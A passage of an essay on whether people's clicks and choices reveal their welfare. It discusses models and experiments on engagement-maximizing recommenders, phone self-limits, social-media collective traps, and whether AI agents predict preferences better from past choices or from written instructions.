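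Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if there is evidence, for example from psychology, that the person misunderstood her options when she made it. That works for Sam, who thought his wasabi was avocado cream, but not for the viewer, who understands her options equally well at noon and at eleven. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that deciding which conditions count as ancillary requires a value judgment that preferences can't supply. In her case they seem to be right. To side with her choices at noon, we need to believe that a person's plans have more authority than her impulses. Many people believe this, but they didn't learn it from her choices.

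### Leaving happiness out

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the standard approach in their 2008 essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argued that when economists say a person maximizes utility, they are describing her choices and not claiming that those choices will make her happy. Economists use the description to predict what people would do under a different tax or market rule, and to ask whether an institution leaves people with further trades they would choose to make. The efficiency tests in *Empirical welfare economics* can be read the same way. Evidence that clips make the viewer miserable therefore doesn't refute the economist's model, which predicted only that she would watch them.

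This is a good defense of economics as a way to predict behavior and compare institutions. It is less useful to someone building a service that acts on the viewer's behalf, because they need a reason to think the service should play another clip. Respect for her choices could be that reason, but at eleven at night she chose the clip over the bedtime she had chosen at noon, so the service would still have to decide which choice to respect.

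Gul and Pesendorfer showed in 2001 that choices can reveal this kind of conflict if the analyst also observes how people choose their menus. A person with one stable ranking never minds having an extra option, because she can ignore it. If the viewer prefers a menu with only bed to one with both bed and a clip, the clip must tempt her. The analyst can't learn this from a log that starts at eleven, when both options are already on the menu.

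### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan examine what happens when a platform ignores such conflicts. Their platform aims only to make its users happy, not to make a profit, but it can observe only their behavior. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

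In their model, a user watches one item after another. She has a reflective self, whose preferences count as what she really wants, and an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item in front of it. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth to her away from the platform.
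- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call it the span of the content.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call this moreishness.

While the reflective self is interested, she watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she still can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. Her expected utility and the expected length of her session are therefore

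utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows all this in advance and doesn't open the app if the utility would be negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and the platform can change either the moreishness or the span of its content.

| Content | p | q | Items watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
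| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 12 |

The last two versions both triple the length of a session, but one removes everything she gained from visiting while the other triples that gain. The platform can't tell them apart from session length alone. If it keeps making its content more moreish, engagement will rise until p passes 0.8, when she will suddenly stop visiting, and the log won't show why.

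Moreishness isn't always bad for her, because more moreish items may also be better ones. Suppose v rises from 3 to 3 + p as the platform makes its content more moreish. Her utility rises slightly, from 4 to a maximum of about 4.2 when p is 0.29. After that, the extra time she loses outweighs the extra enjoyment. A platform that maximizes the length of her session will raise p to about 0.85, where she watches almost eight items and gains nothing.

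Engagement can also mislead when nothing is moreish. Suppose she wants to know how to pair her headphones with her phone. One good video, worth 5 to her, answers the question, so she stops there and gains 4. If the platform instead offers poor videos worth 1.5 each, and she needs four on average, she watches four times as much but gains only 2.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be strictly worse for a user than the best content in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer but has less value per item. Engagement is therefore a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. They compare such content to salad, because a host does no harm by refilling the salad bowl.

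To judge which kind of content it has, a platform can survey people's satisfaction after sessions of different lengths. In the example with p at 0.8, the model implies that she gains an average of about 2.2 from sessions of two items and 0.9 from sessions of six, but loses 2.3 from sessions of ten. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. The platform can also look at who leaves after a suggested break, since the break gives users who were only hooked a chance to stop, while those who are still interested will carry on.

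The platform could also count how many people visit. With p at 0, the user in the example would open the app if her time elsewhere was worth less than 3 per item, but with p at 0.8, it would have to be worth less than 1. Long sessions from a shrinking number of visitors therefore suggest that the content is moreish.

The model assumes that the reflective self is right, a judgment that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion left open. It also assumes that anything a user watches after her reflective self has had enough is worth nothing to her. Some people plan evenings of self-improvement that they would hate, and for them the impulsive self may be the better guide. The model shows that if a user has such a conflict, a platform can't tell from how long she stays which self it is serving.

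### Paying to use a phone less

Researchers can measure such conflicts by letting people restrict themselves in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set a daily time limit for each of these. A new limit took effect the next day, and participants usually couldn't override it immediately.

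Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78 percent of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limits for another three weeks, whereas someone with one stable ranking would pay nothing for a tool that only removes options.

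Participants might have set limits because the tool was new, or to please the researchers, who had encouraged them to match the limits to their ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues answer that the effect hardly declined over the 12 weeks. Participants who used the limits more were also more likely to report signs of addiction in the surveys. However, the researchers expect that offering the limits without guidance would have had a smaller effect.

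A second random group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less therefore seems to weaken the habit. Using a model that combined this result with the effect of the limits, the researchers estimated that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent, if people had no problems with self-control.

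The experiment measured the 22 minutes directly, but the larger figure also depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. Both figures are averages over very different people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent had said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A service that assumed every long session was a lapse would be wrong about many of its users.

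Spending less time on the apps did not make people much happier. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because participants concentrated better and felt less distracted. The limits raised it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from chance. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The interventions were brief, so larger benefits could have taken longer to appear. But an analyst who judged people's choices by happiness would find much less wrong with them than one who judged them by the limits people set for themselves.

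People can also overuse the apps and still be glad to have them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users of social media. They cite estimates that a single platform benefits Americans by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. If these figures are roughly right, people's choices are misleading about whether they want the last part of an hour on Instagram, but not about whether they would rather keep Instagram than lose it.

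### Staying on a platform one would rather nobody used

Even a user's decision to keep an account may not show that the platform makes them better off. The usual way to value an app is to find out how much someone would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out that this is the wrong comparison if the app harms people who don't use it, for example because their friends make all their plans on it.

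Suppose a student's life would be worth 100 to her if nobody used the app, 80 if she and her friends all used it, and 30 if only her friends did. She would want at least 50 to delete her account while her friends keep theirs, so the usual method would put the app's benefit to her at 50. But she would also pay up to 20 for the app to disappear. These answers are consistent because she prefers being on the app to being left out, but would most prefer that nobody used it.

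Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments about TikTok and Instagram with college students, whose answers had real consequences. Both platforms made the students better off by the usual measure, but worse off when the researchers also counted the harm of being left out. An earlier version of the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), reports that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist. Students may suffer more than most people from missing what their friends are doing, so the result might not hold for older users.

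The student in the example has no problem with self-control, and she could be perfectly informed. Staying on the app is the best choice available to her, but it doesn't show the app's overall value because the option she likes best, a world in which nobody uses the app, was never available. Revealed preference theory covers only the options a person was offered, so the error is in treating her choice to stay as a judgment of the app as a whole.

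### What people say and what they choose

If clicks are unreliable, a platform could ask people what they want. A 2025 study by Smitha Milli and coauthors compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for people with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favored posts that were angry and hostile to political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected. The researchers then considered a feed that ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but it might also have shown people more posts from their own side.

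The study shows that people's clicks can differ from their answers, but not that the answers are right. People may say they dislike angry posts because that is the respectable answer. There is now good evidence that they can also find it hard to put what they want into words.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether an AI system learns more about a person from her choices or from her description of them. The data came from 267 Americans, who each chose between two lotteries in 13 problems and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while they wrote, and afterward they made their own choices in 13 new problems. The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a subject's first 13 choices and another copy only the subject's written instructions, then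 asked both to predict the new choices.

The agent given the person's past choices predicted 74 percent of the new ones correctly, compared with 71 percent for the agent given the written instructions. The difference is statistically significant but small, about 0.4 more correct predictions in every 13 choices. With just two past choices, the first agent predicted as well as the one given the instructions. The results were similar with another model, GPT-5.4.

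The written instructions did worse mainly because people wrote them badly. When an AI system wrote the instructions instead, an agent that followed them did about as well as the one that saw the choices, so words can convey this information. About half of the subjects communicated better through choices, a quarter through instructions, and a quarter equally well through both.

Choices had the largest advantage for subjects whose decisions departed most from expected utility. For example, someone might prefer $30 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $45, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $45 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so a person who maximizes expected utility would choose the same way in both. Few people would think to mention this pattern when describing their tastes, but an agent could learn it from examples.

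Subjects also had to decide whether the agent given their choices or the agent given their instructions would choose for them. They mostly picked the one they believed was better, but they were right no more often than chance.

These results are good evidence that an AI system can predict a person's choices from her past ones. They don't show that past choices are a better guide than her instructions to what she wants, because the researchers judged both agents by the subject's later choices. Suppose a subject writes "always take the higher average payment", then takes a safer lottery because she is nervous. The researchers would count her instructions as wrong, although she might have been grateful to an agent that followed them. For lotteries worth a few dollars, what people choose and what they want may differ little. The viewer who stays up watching clips would be a harder case. An agent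 that saw her past choices would correctly predict that she'd watch another clip, while one that had read her instructions might tell her to go to bed.

### Preference satisfaction as a reason to recommend

Developers usually judge a recommender by whether people click on what it suggests. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says that the dominant measures of success, such as click-through rates, use behavior as the ground truth about satisfaction. It also cites Pu and coauthors, who proposed measuring things that clicks can't show, such as how confident people feel about their decisions.

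*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that the usual justification for recommender systems is defective. Researchers often say that these systems estimate people's preferences and use the estimates to find items that are good for those people. This amounts to a theory of welfare in which people are better off the more their preferences are satisfied. According to Khosrowi and Beck, the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on old economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioral sciences have contradicted.

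The viewer's clip shows why the missing account matters. If we infer from her click that she prefers the clip, satisfying that preference seems to make her worse off. If we say she really prefers to go to bed, her clicks don't reveal her preference. Whichever description researchers choose, they can't infer her welfare directly from her click. Edelman and colleagues similarly complain that revealed preferences mix a person's values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or giving in to her family's expectations, and her choices look the same in both cases.

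The best reply is that welfare depends on what people would want if they were properly informed. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* argues that economists are justified in relying on such theories, while accepting that they face serious conceptual and practical problems. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who propose recommenders built on large language models, use a similar idea. They define "considered preferences" as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. On this view, clicks are useful but fallible evidence about welfare.

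This reply defends the theory of welfare better than it defends existing recommenders. A system trained only on clicks has no estimate of what the viewer would choose with more self-control, so its developers can't claim that it satisfies her considered preferences. Someone also has to decide how much self-control is enough, which again requires the value judgments that Edelman and colleagues described. But developers can act on the reply by collecting evidence about considered preferences and checking whether clicks match it.

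Developers could also make the more modest claim that their system serves people better than the feed they would otherwise have. Lazar and colleagues criticize current recommenders severely, but also argue that a purely chronological feed leaves users with too much sorting to do. Comparing two feeds requires a measure of "better" that goes beyond the number of clicks, but not a complete theory of welfare.

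### Matching the check to the doubt

The obvious way to check whether people enjoyed what they clicked on is to give them a short survey right afterwards. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to learn where engagement is a good guide, then relying on engagement there. The survey should not show a predicted rating first, because people's answers move toward it. It should also reach people who rarely respond, which the MovieLens survey mostly failed to do.

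An immediate survey is less useful for checking whether the viewer chose on impulse, because she may still be laughing at the clip when she answers. It would be better to ask her the next morning which of last night's videos she would choose again. By then she has felt the effects of staying up. She may have forgotten most of what she watched, though, and if the feed has changed her tastes, her later judgment will reflect the change.

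Time limits and other commitment devices are stronger evidence about self-control, because people give something up to use them. A platform could offer a limit that takes effect the next day and see who sets one. This will miss people who don't realize they have a problem. Even in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which reminded people of their recent app use, the control group underestimated its future use by about 4 percent. Limits also won't reveal a collective trap, because a student who would be left out if she cut back alone has no reason to set one. To detect such a trap, researchers have to ask what she would pay for everyone to leave.

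None of these checks identifies commitment in Sen's sense. The man who watched the famine report may say the next morning that he would watch it again, and he may set no limit on such reports. The simplest way to find out whether he watched for pleasure is to ask him why he watched.

Letting a user choose between algorithms seems like a natural way to test whether a platform's algorithm serves her or the platform. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tried this in a laboratory. He first measured each subject's attitude to risk, then had them choose from lists of lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm ordered the lists by the subject's expected utility. The other also took into account what each lottery would cost the platform. Suppose a subject slightly prefers a 60 percent chance of $10 to $5 for certain. That gamble costs the platform $6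 on average, so the second algorithm puts the $5 first.

The subjects chose from lists made by each algorithm for ten rounds, and the second algorithm led them to lotteries with lower average payments. They could then pay to change the probability of getting each algorithm in a final ten rounds. On average they were willing to pay for the algorithm that served only them, but the amount had little relation to how much they stood to gain.

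People in Ellis and Huang's experiment were similarly bad at picking the agent that predicted them better. A user's choice of algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm suits her, even after she has tried both. Platforms could strengthen that evidence by showing her, before she chooses, how she rated what each algorithm gave her.
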